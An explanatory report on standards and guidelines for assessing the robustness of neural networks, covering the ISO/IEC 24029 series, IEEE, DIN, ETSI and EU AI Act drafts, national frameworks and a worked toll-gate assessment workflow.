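# Standards for Assessing the Robustness of Neural Networks

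## What is robustness in a neural network, and what is a standard?

Neural networks are the programs behind most current software for recognising images, transcribing speech and writing text. A network's robustness is its ability to maintain its performance when circumstances change, for example when fog blurs a camera image or an attacker alters it. Since 2021, standards bodies have published documents on how to assess robustness. The main ones are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Others cover a single service or industry, and European committees are writing standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

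### What a network computes, and why a good score can mislead

A neural network consists of many simple processing elements joined by weighted links. Each element applies a non-linear function to the values it receives and passes the result on. Developers run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of an image classifier, which it treats as a mathematical function *f*. The input *x* is the list of pixel intensities. The function computes a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as car or airplane, and *f(x)* is the class with the highest probability.

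Developers then measure the network on test data that they kept out of training. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorise its examples. But the test data usually come from the same collection as the training data, so the score only measures performance on similar inputs. Training does not guarantee sensible behaviour on other inputs. The network may rely on features that happen to separate the classes in one collection, and a small change in the pixels can change the class it assigns to an image.

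Researchers long compared image classifiers by accuracy alone, meaning the share of correct answers. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers and found that the distortion needed to change a model's answer scaled linearly with the logarithm of its error rate. Among these models, those that made the fewest errors on ordinary pictures therefore tended to need the least distortion.

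ResNet-50 is an image classifier that researchers commonly train on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Suppose it labels a photograph of a car correctly. A perturbation is a specified change to that input, such as noise, fog or a rotation. A corruption is a perturbation that arises without an attacker, such as mist in front of the lens or excessive compression by the camera's software. The usual test set for corruptions is ImageNet-C. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes it as applying 15 types of distortion to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. A foggy version of the photograph still shows the same car, so the correct label stays the same and an assessor can compare the classifier's outputs before and after the change.

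An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the network get it wrong. The attacker searches for such a change within a limit that the tester sets in advance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) limits the change to 4/255 of the intensity range for each colour value of each pixel, or four steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the original and altered images look much the same to a person. Given an image *x* and a network *f*, the attacker looks for an image *x′* such that *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)* and |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ 4/255 for every colour value *i*.

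Such a test is easy to do badly, because a network that withstands a weak attack looks robust even if a better attack would have succeeded. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image models, was created because published evaluations so often overestimated robustness. It runs the same ensemble of attacks, AutoAttack, against every model.

A distribution shift is a difference in kind between a network's training data and the data it processes in use, where nobody has tampered with individual images. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) covers a range of these shifts. ImageNet-V2 is a mild one, made up of photographs that researchers collected independently by a procedure close to the original. ImageNet-Sketch is a much stronger shift because it replaces photographs with black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A holds 7,500 real photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, and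 the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that standard classifiers perform very poorly on them. This result is more informative about models other than ResNet-50, since researchers chose the images because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Researchers call these photographs "naturally adversarial", but they belong under distribution shift because no attacker altered them.

Some papers also count synthetic fog and snow as distribution shifts. An assessor can compare a synthetically altered picture with its original, but a naturally shifted data set has no originals, so the assessor can only measure how the average score changes from one set to another. The kinds of change also call for separate tests, and a claim that a network is "robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of change. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes ImageNet-C and the natural shifts as complementary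 axes of robustness, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) criticizes most benchmarks for concentrating on attacks and rarely examining natural shifts alongside them.

### "Under any circumstances"

The first part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), usually cited as TR 24029-1, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". Later documents build on this definition. According to a note, the document mainly concerns changes in input data, but the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

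No classifier has this property if the definition is read literally, since none can recognise a car when the camera lens is covered. Even if only sensible pictures counted, no test could include them all. ISO/IEC gives the number of possible 8-bit colour images with *n* pixels as at most 256³ⁿ. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that number has more than 362,000 digits. Even a single photograph has too many altered versions to test. If each colour value can move by up to four steps in either direction, it can take up to nine values, and the number of altered versions can have more than 143,000 digits. By comparison, ImageNet-C, which is large for a test set, has 50,000 images for each corruption. ISO/IEC acknowledges in TR 24029-1 that a test is unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee anything about performance.

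So every assessment needs a narrower claim, and the assessor has to state its limits. One limit is the domain of use, which is the set of inputs the network is meant to handle, described by attributes and their bounds. ISO/IEC calls robustness "inseparable" from the domain. In its example of face capture, the domain might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face visible, and its description would include the drop in performance when the camera angle is too high or too low.

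The assessor also has to name the perturbations and their size, such as rotations of up to five degrees. ISO/IEC rejects the goal of being "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained", because a network could comply fully or not at all depending on which dissimilar inputs the tester chose. A testable claim would be that accuracy stays above 90% on daylight road photographs of a stated resolution, with synthetic fog up to a stated density. The test cannot show whether this is the right claim for a given product.

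### Accuracy, reliability and security

ISO/IEC lists robustness alongside accuracy, reliability and security as properties that designers want, and people easily confuse them. Accuracy measures performance on given data, while robustness concerns how that performance changes when the data change. A classifier that scores 60% in both clear weather and fog is robust to fog but still poor, while one that drops from 95% to 50% is accurate in clear weather but fragile. For this reason, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports clean and adversarial accuracy separately for the same 1,000 images.

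Reliability is broader than robustness and means that a system does its job consistently under stated conditions. The quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, a separate standard for AI systems, treats robustness as one sub-characteristic of reliability. A system can therefore be unreliable for reasons unrelated to changed inputs, such as a server that keeps crashing.

Security is protection against people who mean harm. It overlaps with robustness in the case of adversarial examples, but the two are different properties. Theft of a network's weights is a security failure even though it doesn't change the network's outputs. Fog is a robustness problem that involves no attacker. In May 2023, the European Commission requested standards to support the AI Act, and according to The European Files, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are three separate aspects of the ten in that request.

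### Who writes the documents, and what kinds there are

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". This definition also fits international practice. Standards bodies cannot make their standards binding, although a contract or a statute can.

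Four organisations matter most for robustness standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence and prepared the 24029 series. It had 44 published standards and 48 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the corresponding committee of two European standards organisations. It adopts ISO/IEC documents and writes its own to support EU law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that develops standards under its own procedures. DIN is Germany's national standards body.

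Their documents differ in how much agreement they have and in whether a user can conform to them. An International Standard has the widest agreement. A technical specification (TS) may also contain requirements, but it covers a subject under development, or one on which a committee could not yet agree on a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and to collect feedback. A technical report (TR) only provides information. The current edition of their procedural rules, the Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), bars a technical report from containing requirements, recommendations or permissions. TR 24029-1 is such a report, so nobody can pass or fail it, although it defines robustness for the series. The second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is an International Standard and contains requirements.

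Small groups can write a DIN SPEC within a few months and do not have to reach consensus, according to DIN's *Today’s idea. Tomorrow’s standard*. Any organisation or private individual can start the process with a request, as DIN's *PAS procedure* explains. DIN checks that the result does not conflict with existing standards. A DIN SPEC can later become the basis of a full standard, but until then it represents the judgement of one working group.

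A European standard (EN) is one that a European standards organisation has adopted. It is a harmonised standard if the Commission requested it to help apply EU legislation. Once the Commission finds that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Following the standard then gives a legal presumption of conformity. The European Union uses "technical specification" in its regulation for any document that prescribes technical requirements, so the term is much broader there than ISO's TS.

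### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The verbs in a document show what a user has to do. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, which set the drafting rules, define these verbs (ISO/IEC, 2021). "Shall" marks a requirement, which a user has to satisfy to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. "Can" states only that something is possible, and drafters use "must" only for obligations from outside the document, such as a law.

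ISO/IEC 24029-2 states that clearly defined attributes "shall" determine the domain, which is a requirement, but that training data "should" be representative of the data expected in use, which is only a recommendation. An assessor who never defines the attributes therefore cannot claim conformity, while one whose network learned from unrepresentative data still can, as far as that clause is concerned.

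### From proposal to publication

An International Standard passes through set stages. The voting rules give special weight to P-members, the national bodies that participate actively in the committee. The periods below come from the 2026 Directives.

| Stage | Document | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | A ballot, normally of 12 weeks; two-thirds of the P-members voting have to approve, and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, have to nominate experts |
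| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | The experts write a text |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote within 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard (FDIS) | All national bodies vote within six weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish within six weeks |

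ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require unanimity. At the DIS and FDIS votes, a draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

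A Draft International Standard (DIS) can still undergo technical changes after its vote, but an approved Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) cannot. A DIS that passes and needs no technical changes can be published without an FDIS vote. Voting on the DIS of ISO/IEC 24029-2 ran from 12 July to 4 October 2022, and its cover carried a warning not to refer to it as an International Standard before publication, which came in August 2023. European drafts carry the prefix "prEN" until adoption, and most of the standards that CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is preparing for the AI Act still had it in July 2026.

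## Which standards and guidelines exist, and who are they for?

An organisation assessing a neural network's robustness can use more than a dozen standards and guidelines. Some apply to any network and others to one service or industry, and they are meant for different readers.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is general. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Part 3 is meant to do the same for statistical methods, which estimate robustness from samples of data. DIN SPEC 92001-2 is also general. DIN describes it as a set of quality requirements for every phase in the life of an "AI module", from conception to shutdown.

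Of IEEE's two standards, IEEE 3129 covers image recognition services (IEEE, 2023) and IEEE 3168 covers services that process language. Among the industry documents, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning in aviation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has issued principles for machine learning in medical devices.

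CEN-CENELEC is drafting two standards for the AI Act, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has already published a security standard, EN 304 223. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it covers systems that rely on deep neural networks, including generative AI. China, Japan and Singapore have national documents.

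| Document | Publisher | Type | Date | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | ISO/IEC | Technical report | March 2021 | Published | Overview of existing methods | Anyone choosing a method |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | ISO/IEC | International Standard | August 2023 | Published | Formal methods | AI developers |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | ISO/IEC | Draft International Standard | Draft of December 2025 | Vote closed, not published | Statistical methods | Organisations that build, test or run neural networks |
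| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | DIN | DIN SPEC (PAS) | December 2020 | Published | Robustness requirements over the life cycle | Companies in all sectors |
| IEEE 3129 | IEEE | IEEE standard | June 2023 | Active | Image recognition services | Service providers, developers, users and third-party laboratories |
| IEEE 3168 | IEEE | IEEE standard | Approved March 2024 | Active | Language processing services | Service developers, providers and users |
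| prEN 18229-2 | CEN-CENELEC | Draft European standard | In preparation | Draft | Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| prEN 18282 | CEN-CENELEC | Draft European standard | In preparation | Draft | Cybersecurity under the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | European standard | January 2026 | Published | Baseline security for AI systems | Vendors, integrators and operators |
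| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | Publicly available specification | December 2024 | Published | Safety and AI in road vehicles | Vehicle makers and suppliers |
| Concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 | EASA | Regulator's guidance | March 2024 | Published | Machine learning in aviation | Companies seeking EASA approval |
| Good machine learning practice (N88) | IMDRF | Guiding principles | January 2025 | Published | Medical devices | Device makers and regulators |
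| GB/T 45225 | China's national standards body | Recommended national standard | 2025 | Published | Assessment of deep learning algorithms | Developers, users and outside assessors |
| Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline | AIST, Japan | Institute's guideline | First edition 2020 | Published, with later editions | Quality of machine learning products | Companies that build or supply them |
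| AI Verify | Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation | Testing framework and software | 2022 | Available | Governance principles, including robustness | Companies that develop or deploy AI |

Several related documents came out or went to a vote in the summer of 2026. ISO (2026) lists the July publication of ISO/IEC TR 42106, an overview of how to benchmark the quality characteristics of AI systems. It also lists a vote, open until 24 September, on ISO/IEC 42119-3, a technical specification about verifying and validating AI systems. A month earlier, ISO (2026) had listed the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems, with voting until 18 August. None covers only robustness, but an assessor may well need them alongside the 24029 series.

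### Part 3 is still a draft

According to DIN's project page for the ISO/IEC draft, work on Part 3 began on 22 August 2023, three weeks after Part 2 was published. The draft sent to national bodies is dated 8 December 2025. In Britain, BSI opened the draft to comment as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026) on 2 February 2026. The Greek standards body took comments on the ISO/IEC (2026) text from the same day until 27 March, a month before the international vote ended. The Serbian body's entry for the ISO/IEC draft lists the enquiry as ending on 28 April 2026.

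ISO's catalogue still lists the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 at stage 40.60, "close of voting". The stage code doesn't show the result of the vote, so the next step could be publication, a final draft or, if the vote failed, a revised text. Part 3 is not among the final drafts that ISO circulated in June or July 2026, or among the standards it published in July.

Part 2 was published ten months after its enquiry vote ended in October 2022. If Part 3 takes about as long, it will be published around the end of February 2027, though the number of comments could easily change that date.

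The delay matters to anyone writing a contract now, because the draft can change without notice, according to its cover (ISO/IEC, 2025). A supplier who advertises "ISO/IEC 24029-3 conformity" in December 2026 is therefore referring to a text that may still change. A buyer who wants statistical evidence can still use the method, but should cite the draft by its date and write the important requirements into the contract itself.

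### A possible Part 5, and no visible Part 4

All three existing parts concern neural networks, although companies also use other learned models, such as decision trees. In May 2024 the committee received a proposal for a Part 5 on the "applicability of the methodology to other artificial intelligence algorithms". ISO/IEC lists it as a preliminary work item at stage 00.00, the first stage code, so the committee is considering the subject but has not yet put a formal proposal to a vote.

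There is little sign of progress since. ISO's lists of committee drafts registered in June and July 2026 include neither Part 4 nor Part 5. Work on Part 5 may still be continuing, since experts can spend a long time outlining a preliminary item without public updates. But ISO and IEC cancel preliminary items that don't reach the proposal stage within three years, which for Part 5 would be about May 2027. No public proposal for a Part 4 has turned up, and the numbering alone is weak evidence that one exists.

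### What each reader can do with them

The documents differ in how much access to the network the reader needs. Part 2 addresses AI developers, who hold the structure and weights that a mathematical proof about a network normally requires. Customers usually do not have these. IEEE 3168 is meant for language services, which customers usually reach through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. IEEE expects the developers, providers and users of such a service to learn something about its robustness from the evaluation.

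A customer can do part of a robustness assessment without access to the network's internals. For example, a bank that buys a complaint-sorting service can take 1,000 old complaints, randomly delete or repeat some characters, send both versions to the service and count how often the category changes. The bank can't run attacks that use the network's weights to calculate the most damaging change. A developer and a customer can therefore follow the same standard but produce evidence of different strength.

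IEEE 3129 is written for third-party laboratories as well as providers, developers and users. Laboratories benefit most because it includes test specifications and indicators for corruptions and attacks. Two laboratories that follow the same specifications have some chance of producing comparable figures. With the 24029 series, a laboratory must first get the domain of use, perturbations and thresholds from its client, and two clients with similar products may provide quite different ones.

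The general documents are more useful for designers because they apply before there is anything to test. Under the Part 3 draft, an organisation has to specify its robustness objectives and the metrics for them at the inception stage, when the system is still an idea. It should also set thresholds then, or during design and development if it doesn't yet know what performance to expect. DIN SPEC 92001-2 has the widest stated readership. DIN addresses it to companies in all sectors because they use AI for such a diverse range of applications. A manufacturer with no machine learning specialists could use it as a list of topics to raise with a supplier, but would still need someone to turn those topics into tests.

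Buyers have to look at the type of document as well as its subject. A tender can't sensibly demand conformity with TR 24029-1, because a technical report has no requirements to pass or fail, but it can demand an evaluation under IEEE 3168, which defines metrics and how to calculate them. The buyer then adds a pass threshold, such as a maximum drop in accuracy when 5% of characters are wrong.

Auditors can use the same texts to decide which records to request. The Part 3 draft requires organisations to justify their choice of thresholds in the documentation and to document how the network and its domain change before each re-evaluation. An auditor can check these records without repeating any tests. If the file gives a threshold of 90% but no reason for it, the organisation has failed a requirement even if the network scored 97%. Checking records can reveal a missing step, but it may not reveal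 that a test was badly chosen.

Regulators can cite a standard in a rule, accept it as evidence or ignore it. Under the AI Act, following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, but following an International Standard such as Part 2 does not do so by itself. A provider of high-risk systems therefore has most reason to track the European drafts, and the 24029 series may affect that provider mainly through them.

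EN 304 223 gives vendors, system integrators and operators a shared security baseline. Its 13 principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The risks it lists include poisoned training data and hidden instructions in material that a model reads. Meeting the standard does not show that a model works reliably when its input contains fog or typing errors.

### Who writes them

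ISO and IEC standards are formally the work of national delegations, but a small number of experts do most of the drafting. The subcommittee's working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, is responsible for the 24029 series, and the American National Standards Institute runs the subcommittee's secretariat. National committees, such as DIN's committee on trustworthiness and BSI's ART/1, follow the work and prepare their countries' positions. StandICT.eu, a European project that supports experts in standards work, lists Patrick Bezombes of France as convenor in its entry for the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3.

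Arnault Ioualalen is the editor of all the documents in the 24029 series, according to Numalis, the company he runs. Numalis sells Saimple, a program for analysing and documenting the robustness of AI systems. Ioualalen also contributes to the European trustworthiness framework for the AI Act, and Numalis expects that framework's robustness requirements to rely heavily on the series.

Numalis has a commercial interest here, because a standard that calls for technical evidence enlarges the market for tools that produce it. On the same page, the company argues that organisational measures alone cannot deal with robustness and recommends its own product. The argument is probably right, since nobody can learn how a network behaves in fog from a management procedure. An editor at ISO has to record the group's consensus, and national bodies vote on the result, so one company can't simply write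 its product into the text. But people who know formal methods well enough to draft a standard often make a living from them, so there is still a risk that few members of the group would argue that a cheaper method is good enough.

The working group for IEEE 3129, the image standard, consisted mostly of Chinese companies and universities, along with Microsoft. The same group, chaired by Qing An, produced IEEE 3168, the language standard. National delegations do not vote on IEEE standards, so a group with a common interest can move quickly. IEEE authorised the image standard in November 2021, and its board approved the text 15 months later, in February 2023. The language standard took 22 months. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series has been in progress for more than three years.

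A standard with authors from few countries can be technically sound, and anyone can check whether its indicators make sense, but its tests will reflect the services and attacks its authors know best. IEEE now lists no active projects for the group, so IEEE is not revising either standard. Both can remain active for ten years before IEEE withdraws them for lack of revision, which is a long time in a field where attacks change every year.

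DIN SPEC 92001-2 had the narrowest formal backing, since a temporary consortium wrote it and its named authors approved it. EN 304 223 had the broadest. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that national standards organisations voted on it and that it builds on an earlier ETSI technical specification, TS 104 223. The vote gives the newer document more authority, although voters judge whether a text is acceptable and rarely test its requirements on a real system.

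### Price, access and national adoption

Most of the ISO/IEC texts cost money. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page Part 1 and 67 francs for the 16-page draft of Part 3. In Germany, the publisher DIN Media sells the ISO/IEC (2026) draft from €76.70 including tax. The Greek standards body has put the draft text online, where anyone can read it for free.

These sums are trivial next to the cost of testing a driver-assistance system, but they matter more to a student, a journalist or a small customer who wants to know what a supplier's claim of conformity means. The price of one part can also understate the cost, because some requirements of the Part 3 draft are in three other documents that it makes normative. These are Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology and ISO/IEC 23053 on machine learning systems. A reader who buys only Part 3 will not have all the definitions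 it depends on.

Many documents from bodies other than ISO and IEC are free. ETSI's standards and the guidance from EASA and IMDRF are free, and DIN SPECs written under the PAS procedure normally are too. Price affects which documents people consult. A developer can read ETSI's security principles for free in an afternoon, but the standard definition of robustness is in a report that costs more than twice as much as the Part 3 draft.

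National adoptions mostly republish the same text under a new cover. CEN and CENELEC adopted Part 1 for Europe in December 2023, nearly three years after it was first published, and CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) is identical to the original. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) shows that the European edition has titles in English, German, French and Slovenian. Britain lists its own version as CEN/CENELEC's *PD CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1*. The text is still only a technical report, although the European prefix can give the impression of legal weight.

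The foreword of Part 2 records a link with the European committee, JTC 21, which makes later European use easier. Singapore's national standards shop sells the 23-page ISO/IEC (2023) text of Part 2 under its original number. BSI's draft of Part 3 is also identical to the international one. A company working in several countries therefore needs only one assessment method for the 24029 series, but it may need several sets of evidence for the laws that apply to its product.

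### China, Japan and Singapore

China started early, in 2018, when the China Electronics Standardization Association published T/CESA 1026, a specification for assessing deep learning algorithms, which are algorithms based on neural networks with many layers. It treats robustness as part of reliability. Assessors examine the effects of adversarial examples, training data, data from the surroundings, and the hardware and software on which the algorithm runs. The specification is intended for developers, users and outside assessors. The national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45225, followed in 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it binding.

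The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a Japanese research institute, first published its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* in 2020 and has revised it several times. AIST separates the quality that a customer experiences, such as the avoidance of accidents, from the internal properties that developers can work on. One of these properties is the stability of the trained model, meaning that the model behaves reasonably on inputs that differ from its training data. The developer first decides how serious a failure would be and then looks up how much evidence of stability is appropriate. This gives a small company a basis for deciding when to stop testing, which the ISO/IEC series largely leaves open.

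Singapore's government introduced AI Verify, a software tool for testing AI systems, in 2022, and the code has been open source under the AI Verify Foundation since 2023. A company answers questions about its procedures and runs technical tests on its own model, including tests of robustness, fairness and explainability. For an image classifier, the robustness test can apply corruptions such as blur and noise and measure their effect on performance. The program produces a report that the company can show to customers. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, so the customer has to decide whether a fall in accuracy from, say, 94% to 81% under blur is acceptable.

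## What steps does the general guidance set out?

Two of the general documents cover an assessment from the first goal to the final decision. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the 2021 report that opens the 24029 series, describes a workflow and the methods used in it. DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German document from 2020, contains 53 requirements for managing the risk that a network fails when its inputs change.

### Stating a goal that a test can settle

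The ISO/IEC workflow has six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, conduct them, analyse the outcome, interpret the results and decide whether the network has met the objective. ISO/IEC intends the workflow for classification, interpolation (where a network estimates a number) and more complex tasks.

Suppose a motorway operator photographs each vehicle at its toll gates, uses a network to label it as a car, a van or a lorry, and sets the toll by that label. The developers trained the network on pictures from dry summer days, and the operator wants to know whether it will still work in winter.

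In the first step, the assessor names the properties to test and the metrics that would demonstrate them. Other stakeholders, such as the operator's billing department, may want to approve the resulting decision criteria. The operator might first ask for a network that is "robust to inputs unlike its training data", but ISO/IEC rejects nearly the same goal as too vague. Under that goal, a tester who wants the network to pass could choose pictures from a cloudy autumn day, on which it might get 97% right, over night pictures with headlights shining into the lens, on which it might get 40% right.

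A testable version needs a domain, a perturbation range, a measure and a threshold:

| Part of the goal | At the toll gate |
|---|---|
| Domain of use | Daytime pictures from the operator's own gate cameras, with one whole vehicle in view |
| Perturbation range | Synthetic fog with a visibility of between 200 and 50 metres |
| Measure | Share of vehicles that the network classifies correctly |
| Threshold | At least 95% in fog, and no more than two percentage points below the share for the same pictures without fog |

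A network that scores 99.5% in clear air and 95% in fog reaches the minimum but loses more than the goal allows.

The operator has to choose these numbers. ISO/IEC treats the evaluation as specific to each case because organisations and situations call for different goals and metrics. A threshold of 95% might be acceptable for a toll of a few euros, where drivers can dispute a wrong bill, but it would be far too low for a network that looks for people on the carriageway. The goal also covers only fog. Snow, darkness and mud on the lens each need their own perturbation range, and because the list soon grows long, somebody has to decide which conditions are worth testing.

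### From the protocol to the decision

In the planning step, the assessor chooses the methods, sets up the test environment, plans the data collection and defines the data types, ranges and edge cases. This produces a testing protocol, which states the rationale and objectives of the tests, their design and methodology, the proposed analysis, and how the testers will conduct and monitor the tests and keep records. For more detail, ISO/IEC refers readers to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, the standard for trials of medical devices on people. The comparison is a good one because committing to an analysis before seeing any results makes it much harder for the assessor to switch later to a measure that makes the network look better. The toll operator's protocol would say how many pictures to use and from which gates, which program adds the fog, and what counts as the right answer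 when a car is towing a caravan.

ISO/IEC lists issues with test data that can affect the result, including the scale and diversity of the data, the range of outliers, the choice between real and synthetic data, and the use of adversarial examples or other inputs at the extremes of the domain. It does not go into detail on where the data should come from. Synthetic images of fog, for example, are easy to produce, but the program that generates them may not reproduce the way real fog scatters light from headlights, so it would be sensible to add a few hundred photographs taken on foggy days.

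Testers then carry out the protocol in the real world, in a simulation or in both, and collect the outcomes. In the analysis step, they use these outcomes to calculate the metrics from the first step. For example, the network might correctly classify 1,940 of 2,000 clear pictures and 1,910 of their foggy versions. Its accuracy would then be 97% on the clear pictures and 95.5% on the foggy ones, a drop of 1.5 points, and both figures would satisfy the goal.

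ISO/IEC covers the interpretation step in a single sentence, although much can go wrong here. With 2,000 pictures, the sampling error on the foggy score is about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the accuracy over all such pictures could well be below 95%. The errors may also be concentrated in one kind of picture, which the average would not show. If 70 of the 90 mistakes in fog involve the 300 vans in the sample, the network gets almost one van in four wrong.

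In the last step, the assessor decides whether the network has met the criteria. If it has not, the assessor looks for what was incomplete, incorrect or insufficient and returns to the appropriate earlier step. ISO/IEC's examples of remedies are adding goals, changing or adding metrics, measuring other aspects and re-planning the tests. All of these change the test rather than the network. Sometimes that is right, and the result for vans is a good reason to add a separate threshold for each class. But an operator in a hurry could also lower the threshold to 93% and call it a revised goal. A technical report cannot forbid this, but an honest assessor would keep the failed protocol on file with the reasons for each change. If the developers retrain the network on foggy pictures, the repeat test needs pictures that they did not use in training.

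Retraining may not be enough against attacks. ISO/IEC describes the errors that adversarial examples exploit as built into deep networks and says that known countermeasures work only to a certain degree. It says failed tests are still useful, because a system can raise a warning when it receives an input pattern that caused a failure in testing.

### Three families of methods

ISO/IEC divides the methods for the planning step into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Each kind is used to assess both the system as it stands and what happens when circumstances change.

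| Family | Source of the evidence | Question about the system | Question when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measurements on specified data sets | Do its properties reach a target threshold? | How does the measured performance change? |
| Formal | Mathematical proof over a domain | Are its properties provable on the domain of use? | Do the new conditions still belong to the domain where the proof holds? |
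| Empirical | Experiments, observation and expert judgement | To what degree do its properties hold in the scenario tested? | Do they still hold in other scenarios? |

Statistical methods are the most common. Like empirical methods, they rely on observation, but ISO/IEC distinguishes the two by whether someone else can reproduce the result. Two laboratories with the same network, data set and metric should get the same number, but two experts who watch the same empirical trial may disagree about whether the system behaved well. An assessor can still analyse the experts' ratings statistically, and ISO/IEC considers it usually necessary to use both kinds of method.

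Secondary accounts can blur the distinction between formal and statistical methods. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes formal methods as measuring performance against fixed metrics. That description would also fit a statistical test, and it doesn't mention that formal methods involve proof.

According to ISO/IEC, assessors do not currently use any of these methods to assess robustness as a whole. Each method provides "partial indicators" of one aspect, and the assessor has to combine them. For the toll gate, the fog test covers only 2,000 pictures. A proof might cover every possible change in brightness up to a limit, but provers usually have to rely on approximations because a network has so many inputs and parameters. A proof also leaves out anything missing from its mathematical description, such as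 a spider on the lens. Operating the gate on the motorway for a winter might well reveal that problem, but the results would cover only that winter.

ISO/IEC calls the combination a "conjunction", which suggests that all the indicators have to be good, so a successful winter on the road does not make up for a failed fog test. ISO/IEC leaves the assessor to decide what to do when the indicators conflict.

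### Field trials, later judgement and benchmarks

ISO/IEC presents empirical methods as a complement to statistics and proof when those two are insufficient or not viable. These methods include field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking.

A field trial tests a new system in the actual situations its makers intend it for, including both the environment and the process of use, sometimes with a restricted group of users. The bibliography in Russia's national edition of the report, ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), lists trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport, a telephone service for rail information, voice-activated home banking and a robot at a train station. Some entries have little to do with neural networks, such as the first human trial of a sealant for blood vessels.

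Beede and colleagues (2020) observed nurses at clinics in Thailand using a deep learning system that detects diabetic eye disease. The system rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, often because the room was not dark enough. A test on an existing collection of eye photographs could easily have missed this problem, since it arose from conditions and routines in the clinics.

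A trial needs to cover more than one scenario to test robustness. The toll operator could run the network for a winter at one gate in a foggy valley and another on an exposed ridge, while staff check a sample of the bills by hand. If the error rate is similar at both gates, the operator has some evidence that performance carries over from one setting to another. Trials are slow, though, and the operator can't arrange the weather it wants to test, such as a week of dense fog. Trials can also expose people to the failures that the assessor is looking for, which is a reason to restrict who uses the network and keep a person in charge of the decisions.

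A posteriori testing means judging a system's outputs after it has produced them. It suits tasks where a tester can't write down a single right answer beforehand. The works on this subject in the ГОСТ Р bibliography concern machine translation, where two quite different sentences can both be correct. The earliest is Van Slype's 1979 critical study of evaluation methods, written for the Commission of the European Communities.

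An assessor can turn this kind of judgement into a robustness test. For example, a system translates 200 sentences, then translates them again with typing errors added to the source text. Translators rate all 400 translations without knowing which came from the text with errors, and the assessor compares the average ratings. At least two people should rate each translation so that the assessor can see how much raters differ, because a drop of half a point means little if they typically differ by a whole point.

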